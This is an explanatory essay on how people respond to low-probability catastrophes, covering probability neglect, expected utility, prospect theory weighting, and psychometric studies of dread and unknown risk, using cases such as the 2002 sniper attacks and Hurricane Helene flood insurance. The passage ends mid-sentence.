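# Probability neglect and dread in public responses to low-probability catastrophes

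## What is puzzling about how people respond to rare disasters?

For half a century, psychologists and economists have studied how people respond to severe but unlikely harms, such as plane crashes, nuclear accidents, floods and earthquakes. They have found two reactions that are hard to reconcile. People sometimes go to great trouble to avoid a danger that will almost certainly never reach them, and sometimes do nothing about a larger one. The first reaction is usually called probability neglect, a name from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002). It means responding to how bad an outcome is while giving too little weight to how likely it is.

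When snipers attacked people around Washington, DC, in 2002, schools cancelled outdoor activities, restaurants removed their outdoor tables, and some residents bought body armour or avoided gyms with exposed windows, according to a book summary by getAbstract. The summary assumes 5 million people in the area and one shooting every three days, which gives any one resident a daily chance of being shot of about 1 in 15 million. (The summary gives one in a million, which looks like a mistake, but either chance is tiny.) A year earlier, after the September 11 attacks, many Americans had stopped flying, bought gas masks and radiation detectors, and rushed to get prescriptions for Cipro, an antibiotic that most experts thought unnecessary as a defence against anthrax.

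The contrasting case is Hurricane Helene, which flooded large parts of the southeastern United States in September 2024. Only 2 percent of households in the flooded parts of Georgia and the Carolinas had flood insurance, according to Scientific American's *Hurricane Helene Survivors Face a Second Disaster*. A Washington Post analysis of federal policy counts, published in IBJ's *Thousands of uninsured homes were in Helene's path*, put the figure at 0.8 percent in the affected inland counties of seven states, compared with 21 percent in the coastal ones. Fortune (2024) quoted an estimate that about 6 percent of homeowners nationwide have flood insurance.

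Flood risk varies so much from house to house that no single number describes the places Helene hit. But even a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of flooding is about forty times the risk from a full year of sniping at the 2002 rate, which is about 1 in 41,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because a bullet may kill, while a flood more often ruins a house. Comparing a tiny chance of death with a larger chance of a ruined house requires a rule that combines likelihood with severity.

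### The expected-utility benchmark

Decision theorists have such a rule. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, set it out for exactly this kind of choice. List the things that might happen, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and add up:

$$EU(A)=\sum_i P(E_i)\,U(X_i)$$

Here $A$ is an action, $P(E_i)$ is the probability of event $i$, and $U(X_i)$ is the utility (the personal value) of the outcome if that event occurs. In their example, a traveller is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of sun is 0.6 and the chance of rain is 0.4. Carrying it is worth 1 in either weather, so its expected utility is 1.0. Leaving it at home is worth 2 in sun and 0 in rain, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. This is higher, so the traveller should leave it at home.

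The case for the rule is that anyone who breaks it must also break some simpler principle that almost everyone accepts. One such principle is transitivity, which requires a person who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Suppose someone instead prefers C to A, and starts with C. They will pay a cent to swap C for B, another to swap B for A and a third to swap A for C, which leaves them with C again and three cents poorer.

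A homeowner has a 1-in-100 chance each year of losing $100,000. The fair premium, meaning the probability of the loss times its size, is 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000. A homeowner who dislikes risk will pay more than that, by an amount that depends on their wealth and the shape of their utility function. If they own $250,000 in all and their utility is the logarithm of their wealth (a common textbook choice), their willingness to pay, the most they would give to be rid of the risk, is about $1,274.

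If the chance falls tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, the fair premium falls to $100 and the same homeowner's willingness to pay falls to about $128. Risk aversion therefore raises both prices by roughly a quarter and leaves the ratio between them at almost exactly ten to one. Under this benchmark, a wide range of spending levels is reasonable, but spending should fall nearly in proportion to the probability. In Sunstein's example, somebody might reasonably pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900, but something is wrong if they would also pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of the same loss. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report behaviour of roughly this kind, in which willingness to pay to eliminate a vividly described cancer risk did not vary across a tenfold difference in the risk.

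### Do people simply get the odds wrong?

In the benchmark, the probabilities are given, but most people have to guess them. One way to guess is by availability, which means judging an event likely because examples of it come easily to mind. This often works because common events are usually easier to recall, but a recent disaster or a vivid film can also make an event easy to recall without making it more frequent.

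The standard evidence comes from Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), who asked people in Oregon about 41 causes of death in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. In one experiment, they told one group that motor accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and another that electrocution killed 1,000, then asked both to estimate the yearly toll of the other 40 causes. Both groups ranked the causes roughly correctly, but they overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones, so their estimates covered a much narrower range than the true figures.

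Besides this general flattening, respondents gave some causes of death higher estimates than others of similar frequency. Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve showing the typical estimate for a cause of a given true frequency, then looked at which causes lay above or below it. The table gives some of their results for the group that knew the motor-accident figure. A number above 1 in the last column means that respondents gave the cause a higher estimate than its frequency alone would predict.

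| Cause of death | True deaths a year | Average estimate (geometric mean) | Estimate relative to the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 1.97 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.82 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 1.77 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.10 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.54 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.49 |

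Relative to the curve, respondents also overestimated deaths from pregnancy and childbirth, motor accidents, all accidents combined and all cancers combined, and underestimated deaths from tuberculosis, stomach cancer and smallpox vaccination. They "overestimated" homicide only in this relative sense, since their estimate was less than half the true toll.

Lichtenstein and colleagues thought the causes of death that people overestimated were mostly sensational and the ones they underestimated were mostly undramatic, and they suspected that news coverage contributed to these errors. Over 184 days, the local paper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, though suicide was the more common cause of death. When the researchers explained these sources of error to new respondents and asked them to make allowances, the respondents' estimates were no more accurate.

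Textbooks have repeated this story ever since, and half of it has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data together with later German and Swiss studies that used the same list of causes. Newspapers and other media overrepresented dramatic deaths in all three. People's own estimates favoured dramatic deaths only in the original data, and the three sets combined gave moderate evidence that no such bias exists. What did predict the estimates everywhere was how many cases people could recall among their own family and acquaintances. Pachur compared rank orders, which cannot show whether estimates cover too narrow a range, so the overestimation of rare causes survives his analysis. (It has a weakness of its own, in that the point where overestimates gave way to underestimates moved from about 800 deaths a year to about 250 when the example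 figure was lower.)

This more personal kind of recall could explain a good deal about Helene, if few people in the inland counties knew anyone who had lost a house to a flood. It fits less well with the 1978 respondents, who estimated flood deaths at four times the true number, though a person may believe that floods kill many people and still never picture one on their own street. Availability also concerns only the odds people believe, and does not explain how they use odds they are told.

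### What small probabilities weigh

Prospect theory, the best-known psychological alternative to expected utility, describes choices in which the odds are stated. In *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed that people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight, a distorted version of its probability, and generally give small probabilities too much weight. They suggested that this might partly explain the appeal of both insurance and lottery tickets.

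In a later version, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the distortion a formula. For losses the weight of a probability $p$ is

$$w^-(p)=\frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta}+(1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}$$

with a median estimate of $\delta = 0.69$. (If $\delta$ were 1, the weight would equal the probability.) For a 1 percent chance, $0.01^{0.69}$ is 0.0417 and $0.99^{0.69}$ is 0.9931. Their sum, 1.0348, raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.0508, and 0.0417 divided by 1.0508 is 0.0397. A 1 percent chance of loss therefore weighs about as much as a 4 percent chance ought to.

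The price the homeowner would pay for insurance also depends on how painful the loss would be. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the pain of a loss grows a little more slowly than its size, as the loss raised to the power 0.88. With this estimate and the weight for a 1 percent chance, the homeowner would pay at most about $2,550, or two and a half times the fair premium. For a 1-in-1,000 chance, the weight is 0.0084 and the price is about $440, more than four times the fair premium. A tenfold fall in the danger therefore lowers the price less than sixfold. This mild form of probability neglect comes from the shape of the curve alone. As Sunstein notes, prospect theory has no special role for emotion. The formula gives the same weight to a 1 percent chance of a sniper's bullet as to a 1 percent chance of a burst pipe, even if they differ in dread risk (roughly, how dreadful and uncontrollable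 a hazard seems).

These prices are somewhat doubtful because the estimates come from only 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who were paid a flat fee to choose between gambles and sure amounts. None of the gambles had a probability below 1 percent. The median student would accept a sure loss of $3 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $200, and a sure loss of $14 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $400. The fair premiums are $2 and $4, so both answers give the small chance too much weight, but by rather different amounts. Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit only for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, and they warned that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

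### Unknown odds, and how researchers ask

Before calling someone's response to a rare disaster a mistake, one has to ask whether they could have known its probability. Economists call a situation risk when people can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and uncertainty when they cannot. A homeowner judging the chance of a flood from a century of river records faces something close to risk, while someone wondering in October 2001 whether terrorists would spread anthrax in their city faced something much closer to uncertainty. People treat the two differently even when nothing frightening is at stake. Daniel Ellsberg observed in 1961 that people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one where the mix is unknown.

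Sunstein concedes that people who cannot assign probabilities might do well to choose the action whose worst result is least bad. That is a good defence of getting a gas mask in some cases. It is a weaker defence of how people responded to the snipers, because one line of arithmetic was enough to put a rough upper limit on the danger. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the errors they had measured would be at least as large for risks without good statistics, such as those from nuclear waste and recombinant DNA research.

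How responsive people seem to be to probability can also depend on how researchers ask. In a within-group design, the same people give a price for several probabilities, say 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000. In a between-group design, one group sees only the first figure and another sees only the second, and the researcher compares their average answers. Within-group designs tend to make people look more responsive than they otherwise would, because people can more or less infer that the probability matters when it is what changes between questions. Between-group designs are closer to ordinary life, in which a household faces one flood risk and has nothing to compare it with.

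But when groups shown different probabilities respond alike, the cause is ambiguous. Fear may have crowded out the number, or people may just have little sense of what 1 in 100,000 means. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested this with information about accidents at a chemical plant, a fairly worrying subject, and compared the plant's risk with others such as death in a car crash. They concluded that people need fairly rich context, including comparison scenarios from elsewhere on the probability scale, to tell one low probability from another. To attribute similar responses to fear, an experimenter therefore needs a comparison group that sees the same probabilities attached to an unemotional subject.

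### Where overweighting fails

Even with these allowances, the two cases do not fit one theory. If people give too much weight to small probabilities, it makes sense that they bought body armour against a very remote danger, and that they would have bought nearly as much if the danger had been even more remote. But the same theory implies that a homeowner with a 1-in-100 chance of flooding should be eager to buy insurance even at more than twice the fair premium, and hardly anybody in the inland counties that Helene flooded had a policy.

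High prices and people's mistaken belief that their homes are safe probably both contribute to low take-up (the share of exposed households that hold a policy). But *High Stakes Decision Making* recounts a 1993 laboratory experiment by McClelland, Schulze and Coursey in which many people bid zero for insurance, even though there was no local flood history to misremember. They apparently thought the chance of a loss was too small to bother with, as if any chance below some threshold were zero. A person who thinks this way won't buy insurance at any price. Overweighting small probabilities can explain why people pay too much to avoid one rare disaster, but not why they pay nothing to avoid another that is at least as likely.

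## What makes one hazard more frightening than another?

If people respond differently to a bullet and a burst pipe that are equally likely, something about the hazards themselves must explain the difference. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to identify it without asking people how they felt.

### Starr's accident records

Starr, in *Social benefit versus technological risk*, assumed that societies arrive by trial, error and correction at an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. If so, researchers can infer how much risk people accept from how much they already live with, a method called revealed preferences. Starr compared the death rates from several activities with estimates of their monetary benefit per person. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be about eight times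 as deadly and still be accepted. For the same benefit, people also seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as food preservatives.

Starr attached caveats that later writers often dropped when citing these numbers. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted the curves to his data. For voluntary activities, they found that risk rose with the 1.8 power of the benefit rather than the cube. Starr had only four points for involuntary risks: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had given natural hazards no benefit, so their position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen left them out, the other three points gave a power of about six. The voluntary and involuntary curves also crossed, so no single ratio, 1,000 or otherwise, separates them.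 Otway and Cohen did not believe their own exponents either, because moving one point would change them greatly.

The money estimates depended just as heavily on assumptions. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, based on how much national income might fall without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utility industry instead and got about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of benefit, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

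The main difficulty is that accident records show how many people died, but people decide which hazards to accept based on how dangerous they think those hazards are. Better records would not remove this difficulty, so anyone who wants to know what people think will probably have to ask them.

### Rating thirty hazards

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two co-workers gave long questionnaires to 76 people, drawn from the League of Women Voters in Oregon and members' husbands. In their approach, which became known as the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many characteristics and researchers analyse the ratings statistically. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with almost the same wording, and *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) describes each step.

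Everyone considered the same 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some people judged only the benefits to society, and the rest judged only the risk of dying. Those judging risk put the 30 items in order, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so that an item twice as risky got 20.

Both groups then said whether each risk was too high, acceptable, or low enough that it could safely be higher, and by what factor it should change. In 2013, the people who had judged risk gave motor vehicles an average risk score of 50 and wanted them to be 7.9 times safer. Dividing 50 by 7.9 gives an acceptable risk level of 6.3.

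In the last and most influential part, everyone rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine scales. The table lists the scales with the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber obtained for three of the hazards. The label before "to" describes a rating of 1, and the label after it describes a rating of 7.

| Scale | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 | 3.86 |
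| Immediate to delayed death or injury | 4.39 | 2.23 | 5.74 |
| Known to unknown, for the people exposed | 3.59 | 2.14 | 3.89 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.47 | 2.15 | 2.32 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 | 3.52 |
| New to old | 3.73 | 5.70 | 4.90 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 5.97 | 4.10 | 2.01 |
| Common to dreaded | 5.28 | 2.56 | 2.49 |
| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 | 3.19 |

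X-rays and nuclear power both involve radiation, and people thought that those exposed to either one understood its risks about equally well. But people dreaded nuclear power far more and thought it much more likely to kill many people at once.

### From ratings to factors

Nine ratings for each of 30 hazards are hard to take in, and many of them overlap. People who call a risk voluntary, for example, tend to call it controllable too. Factor analysis shows how many separate things the scales measure. The invented ratings below show how it works. Each number stands for an average over many people, and 7 means very dreaded, very likely to be fatal, very new or very poorly known.

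| Hazard (invented ratings) | Dreaded | Fatal | New | Unknown to those exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene laboratory | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Large dam | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| New sweetener | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Stepladder | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The researcher first correlates every pair of columns. In this table, the dread and fatality ratings have a correlation of 0.95, as do the ratings for newness and lack of knowledge. The correlation between dread and newness is exactly zero. The four columns therefore seem to hold only two kinds of information.

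One can check this by trying to rebuild a column from the others. In this example, the fatality rating always equals

$$4+0.75\,(\text{dread}-4)-0.25\,(\text{newness}-4)$$

For the dam, that is 4 + 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × (−2) = 6, as in the table. A similar formula gives the last column, so the other two columns can be calculated from each hazard's dread and newness.

Real ratings are messier, so researchers usually summarise them by computer. The program rescales the ratings so that the scales are comparable, then finds the weighted sum of the scales that varies most from hazard to hazard. This sum is the first factor (strictly, the first principal component). Each later factor is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier factors. A scale's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. Researchers use their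 judgement to name each factor, based on which scales have large loadings.

In the 2013 data, two factors accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the nine scales, and a third would have added only 6 percent. Dread (0.90), lack of control (0.88) and killing many people at once (0.85) had high loadings on one factor, and fatality and involuntary exposure had somewhat lower loadings on it. Lack of knowledge, newness and delayed effects had high loadings on the other.

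### The map of hazards

Two factors explain most of the variation in how people rate the characteristics of hazards, so researchers can plot each hazard as a point on a two-dimensional map. The best-known map, in *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987), is based on 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. The horizontal axis is dread risk, which combines dread, lack of control, fatal consequences, catastrophic potential and an unfair distribution of harm. The vertical axis is unknown risk, which is the extent to which people see the harms as new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood.

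In an earlier paper, *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein named some hazards from each corner of such a map.

| | Low dread risk | High dread risk |
|---|---|---|
| High unknown risk | Microwave ovens, contraceptives, water chlorination, antibiotics | DNA technology, nuclear reactors, radioactive waste, orbiting satellites |
| Low unknown risk | Bicycles, power mowers, cars, recreational boating | Nerve gas, dams, coal mining, commercial aviation |

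The map mattered to policymakers because a hazard's position predicted what people wanted done about it. Slovic and his co-authors found that dread risk was the most important factor. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier ordinary people judged it to be, the more they wanted the risk reduced, and the more they favoured strict regulation. A hazard's position also predicted its signal value, which is the extent to which people would see a small accident, such as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, as a warning of worse to come.

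Several studies found the same two factors, sometimes with a third that reflected how many people were exposed. Splitting nuclear power into uranium mining, waste transport and reactor accidents made little difference to these factors.

People would understandably dread a sniper, whose victims have no choice, little control and a high chance of dying. Floods are harder to classify. They are old and familiar, which should put them low on unknown risk, but nobody chooses to be in one and a bad one can kill many people at once. These nine scales give no reason to expect that so few households would insure against floods. But how people rate the risk of dying in a flood may be a poor guide to whether a household will pay to protect its house.

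### Where experts differ

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked three lay groups and a group of risk experts to judge the riskiness of 30 hazards. Students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power first. Members of the Active Club, a business and professional group, ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked motor vehicles first, close to the lay view, but they ranked X-rays seventh, while no lay group ranked them higher than 17th.

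The experts' scores followed the best available estimates of annual deaths so closely that the researchers thought the experts simply meant annual deaths by "risk". None of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' scores. The lay groups' scores tracked annual deaths only moderately well, but were closely related to dread and to the chance that an accident would be fatal.

The lay respondents' scores also reflected how many people they thought each hazard killed. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' scores almost perfectly from dread, lethality, and the respondents' own estimates of how many people a hazard kills in a normal year and would kill in a disastrous one. Nearly 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were a disastrous one for nuclear power, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000.

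The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it in a given year were about 2,000,000 to 1 for 100 reactors. Prompt deaths exclude later cancers, which the respondents may well have counted. Slovic and his co-authors concluded that disaster potential explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its annual deaths.

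At least part of the dispute about nuclear power was an ordinary disagreement about facts. Somebody who believes that a reactor accident could kill 100,000 people has a good reason to rank nuclear power as riskier than X-rays, whatever they feel about it. If experts and the public also mean different things by "risk", more accurate death statistics would settle only part of the argument. The rankings cannot show whether the public's broader meaning is a mistake.

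### What has held up since 1978

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans through an online labour market and kept the 75 who were clearly reading the instructions. People's rankings of the hazards had barely changed in 35 years. The rank correlation with 1978 was 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Nuclear power ranked second in risk, behind handguns, while motor vehicles ranked sixth and X-rays were still among the bottom eight.

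Two factors again summarised the nine scales, but grouped them differently. In 1978, lack of control and involuntary exposure belonged with the "unknown" factor, and even dread loaded slightly more heavily on that factor (0.67) than on the one researchers later called dread risk (0.60). By 2013, dread, lack of control and catastrophic potential clearly belonged together, much as they had on the maps of the 1980s. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples were too small for a proper statistical comparison of the factors.

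Nuclear power was an outlier on both dread and unknown risk in 1978. In 2013 people still dreaded it, but it ranked only tenth on unknown risk. Vaccinations had risen on both factors, as had school and college football.

The link between how risky people thought a hazard was and how much safer they wanted it to be did not replicate. In 1978, the correlation was 0.75 in one half of the sample and 0.66 in the other. In 2013, the corresponding figures were 0.25 and 0.19, and neither differed reliably from zero. People also called risks too high less often, in 26 percent of their judgements compared with 50 percent in 1978.

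Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the hazards had become safer, which could explain why overall demand for safety fell but doesn't obviously explain why the riskiest items no longer stood out. Handguns got the highest risk score, but the average respondent wanted almost no change in how risky they were. Averaging may explain this, since the answers of people who want much stricter gun laws and people who want looser ones would partly cancel out. With only 30 hazards, a true correlation of 0.5 could also easily have produced one of 0.25 in the sample. Still, these results are some reason to be less sure that dread leads people to demand regulation, the claim that gave the map its practical importance.

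A much larger study, *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024), raises doubts about the map itself. Hussain, Mata and Wulff built a dataset, the Basel Risk Norms, covering 1,004 risks that range from vaccination and nuclear energy to artificial intelligence. They began with 10,351 English nouns and verbs, then used human votes and software that measures similarity of meaning to pick out words that people could plausibly understand as risks. One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the items were, each judging about 100. A separate sample of 2,360 people rated them on nine scales very like those of 1978.

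Hussain and colleagues used a risk's average ratings on nine scales to predict how risky people would judge it to be. The ratings accounted for 81.8 percent of the variation in average riskiness among risks that the researchers had held back when fitting their model. The scales, which Fischhoff and his co-workers chose in the 1970s, evidently capture much of what people mean when they call something risky.

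The evidence for the two-factor structure was weaker. The first two components accounted for almost 80 percent of the variation in the nine scales, about as much as in the earlier studies, but nearly all of that came from the first, which resembles dread risk. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth, so there is no clear reason to stop at two. The second component also didn't match unknown risk. Some scales that should have defined it, such as newness and whether the people exposed know the risk, were related at least as strongly to the first component.

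A hand-picked list of 30 technologies and a list of 1,004 words may contain different mixtures of hazards. If so, how clearly unknown risk separates from dread depends on which items the researchers chose. Dread risk seems to be the more robust of the two factors. The first component had a correlation of 0.82 with riskiness, so it alone accounts for about 67 percent of the variation.

### Sjöberg's objections

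The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg spent years arguing that the whole psychometric approach was misleading, and he presents the case in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*. Nearly all of the many replications that researchers often cite in the paradigm's defense used the same method, so they would also repeat any flaw in it. He claims that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, that novelty matters little, and that researchers have not measured dread properly.

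The wording of the dread scale gives him some support. In the 2013 version, respondents judge whether a risk is one that people "have learned to live with" and can think about fairly calmly, or one for which they have great dread, at the level of a gut reaction. But a person could be used to a danger and still dread it. The question is also about what people in general feel, so a respondent who has no feelings about pesticides can answer it by guessing how others feel. The Basel version refers to "individuals" in much the same way. A high dread rating may therefore reflect a widely shared belief about which hazards are dreadful more than anyone's fear.

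Hussain and colleagues also have some evidence that the nine scales miss part of the feeling. After they added data on the words that a hazard's name brings to mind, they could predict 91.0 percent of the variation in riskiness, up from 81.8 percent. Much of what the scales had missed was related to emotion and how common or familiar a word was. This fits Sjöberg's complaint about measurement, but not his further claim that dread has little power, because better measurement would presumably make the role of feeling look larger.

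Fox-Glassman and Weber found mixed results on whether newer hazards seem riskier. When they used all nine scales to predict perceived risk, newer hazards seemed riskier, and each one-point step towards "new" added about 14 points to the risk score. When they used the two factors instead, hazards that scored high on unknown risk, which are mostly the newer ones, seemed less risky.

This is probably because the poorly understood items on the list, such as food colouring and contraceptives, are also ones that people think unlikely to kill. Newness appears to make a hazard more worrying when the analysis controls for the other scales. Without those controls, the perceived harmlessness of items like food colouring hides the effect, so a researcher could use these data to support or contradict Sjöberg.

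Sjöberg also disputes the contrast between experts and the public. He argues that experts' risk perception has much the same structure and level as everyone else's, except that they rate the risks they are responsible for managing as drastically smaller. This is hard to reconcile with the 1979 finding that the experts' scores had no relation to the nine characteristics. The rankings cannot settle the dispute about level, because they show only the order in which a group puts hazards, and a group that thinks everything is dangerous can produce the same order as one that thinks everything is safe.

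### What averaging hides

The ratings explain 82 percent of the variation in perceived risk, yet Sjöberg says the model leaves most of it unexplained. Much of this discrepancy arises because there are two kinds of variation. Hussain and colleagues explained why the average person rates one hazard above another, while a critic may want to know why one person fears nuclear power and their neighbour does not.

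Averaging can make a large difference to the numbers. Suppose that two scales have a correlation of $\rho$ across hazards once all personal quirks are removed. Let the true differences between hazards have a variance of 1 on each scale, and let each person's quirks add a variance of $\sigma^2$, independently on the two scales. If the researcher averages $n$ people before correlating, the expected correlation is roughly

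$$r_n=\frac{\rho}{1+\sigma^2/n}$$

With $\rho=0.8$ and $\sigma^2=4$, single ratings give a correlation of 0.8/5 = 0.16. Averaging the same ratings over 75 people raises it to 0.8/(1 + 4/75) = 0.76.

If people's answers differ mostly because of carelessness, averaging them is right because it removes noise. But if they differ because people really disagree, the strong correlation describes an average person who may not resemble anyone in the sample.

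Slovic and colleagues tested for this problem in their own data. Using ratings from 95 laypeople in earlier studies, they checked, for each of 30 hazards, whether the people who thought it riskier also rated it higher on the nine characteristics. Six of the nine had almost no relationship with perceived risk. For catastrophic potential, the average correlation was 0.11. Dread was more closely related to perceived risk, with a correlation of at least 0.20 for 13 of the 30 hazards, and the severity of an accident reached that level for 22. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 percent of the variation between people. Slovic and his colleagues called these results modest support for applying their theory to individuals, which seems to overstate them.

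A partial defence is that if everybody in a sample dreads nuclear power, dread cannot explain why some of them think it riskier than others do, however important it is to all of them. A fair test needs people who really disagree. Slovic and his co-authors cite a survey by Gardner and colleagues of 367 people's views on nuclear power, whose respondents included Sierra Club members, car-wash attendants and nuclear engineers. The researchers found many of the same relationships across these individuals that others had found across hazards.

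Researchers can also map hazards without asking people to rate their characteristics. In a study by Johnson and Tversky that Slovic and his co-authors describe, people judged how similar pairs of hazards were. They thought homicide was similar to war and terrorism, even though its ratings on the usual scales were very different. The resulting map differed from the one based on rating scales. Slovic and his co-authors concluded that people have no single mental map of hazards, and that what researchers find depends partly on how they ask.

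### Correlation and cause

Dread and perceived risk are highly correlated, so asking a few dozen people how dreadful, deadly and uncontrollable a new technology seems is a reasonable way to predict how the public will respond to it. The correlation does not by itself show that dread makes people think a hazard is risky, or that a government could make a technology seem safer by making it less dreadful.

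The ratings can't show that dread makes a hazard seem riskier, because the influence could run the other way. People who have already decided that nuclear power is dangerous may call it dreadful, uncontrollable and unfair just to say that they don't like it. In the Basel study, different people rated riskiness and dread, so no one could have adjusted one rating to be consistent with the other. But a hazard's bad reputation could still have affected both groups, whether it came from newspapers, films, a famous accident or real danger.

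Statistical controls do little to separate the characteristics when they overlap so much. In the 2013 data, Fox-Glassman and Weber found that dread correlated strongly with perceived risk on its own, but had no reliable relationship with it once they controlled for the other eight scales. The same analysis implied that more controllable hazards seem riskier, which is the opposite of what almost everyone in the field would expect. With 30 hazards, nine overlapping scales and a dread rating that tends to rise with severity and fall with control, there may be too little independent variation to tell which characteristic affects perceived risk.

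Slovic and his co-authors suggested studying invented hazards. A researcher could describe some that are catastrophic but well understood, others that are poorly understood but kill one person at a time, and so on for every combination, so that no two characteristics consistently go together. Each respondent would then judge the whole set. This would at least show which parts of a description change people's judgements, although an imaginary hazard may arouse less feeling than a real one.

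None of the nine scales measures how likely people think a disaster is. The severity scale comes closest, but it measures how likely they think death is once something has gone wrong. People who dread nuclear power may be ignoring the low probability of an accident, or they may have considered it and think it higher than engineers do. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only with experiments that tell people the probability and vary it.

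## Does fear make people ignore how likely a harm is?

Probability neglect, as Sunstein defines it, occurs when a harm arouses strong emotion and "people tend to focus on the adverse outcome, not on its likelihood". He accepts that large differences in probability often affect what people do, though by far less than the standard theory predicts, so he is not claiming that frightened people disregard probability altogether. He also thinks that people respond weakly to differences among small probabilities even without strong emotion, which makes it harder to say how much fear contributes.

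An experimenter can test how fear affects people's sensitivity to probability by telling them the probability of a harm and asking what they would pay to avoid it. Under the expected-utility benchmark, payments should rise nearly tenfold when the probability does. If people pay only three times as much to avoid something they don't much fear, they are insensitive to probability even without fear. If they pay only one and a half times as much to avoid something frightening, fear has made them even less sensitive. They have ignored probability entirely only if they pay the same amount at both probabilities.

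### Small probabilities without much fear

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman asked separate groups what they would pay for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. According to Sunstein, the average payment was the same for all three, although the largest risk is a hundred times the smallest. They got much the same result for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

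The usual explanation is evaluability, which is how easily a person can judge a number on its own. Someone who sees only "1 in 100,000" knows that it is small, but 1 in 10 million is also small, and most people have no experience to tell them how differently to treat the two. This would explain why Kunreuther and his co-authors found that people needed comparisons with other risks to tell low probabilities apart.

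Evaluability can't be the whole explanation, because people also respond weakly when they see several probabilities side by side. Sunstein describes an early survey by Jones-Lee and colleagues in which more than 40 percent of respondents would pay the same amount despite a large change in the risk of death. In a later survey on road injuries, people would pay only 20 percent more to reduce a risk by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the larger reduction is three times as valuable under the benchmark. Respondents surely knew that the larger reduction was better, but they could know this without knowing how much more to pay for it.

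Serious injuries and chemical plants can frighten people, so fear may already have affected the answers in these surveys. It is less likely to affect decisions about warranties for household products, since few people dread a broken appliance. Sunstein cites a study by Hogarth and Kunreuther in which people explaining why they would buy a warranty did not mention the chance of needing a repair without being prompted.

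Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical questions, and markets may behave differently. Sunstein notes that car prices reflect differences in the chance of a serious accident. A fairly small number of attentive buyers could produce that pattern, so many people may still be insensitive to probability.

### A shock and a fine

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that the weight people give to a probability depends on how they feel about the outcome. They distinguished affect-rich outcomes, which arouse strong feeling, from affect-poor ones, such as a small fine. In their theory, people react strongly when an affect-rich outcome first becomes possible or becomes certain, but relatively little to changes in probability in between.

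One of their findings is difficult for both expected utility and prospect theory. People preferred an affect-poor prize to an affect-rich one when they were certain to get whichever they chose, but preferred the affect-rich prize when the chance of getting either was low. Both theories multiply the value of a prize by a weight that depends only on its probability. If prizes $A$ and $B$ have the same probability $p$, then

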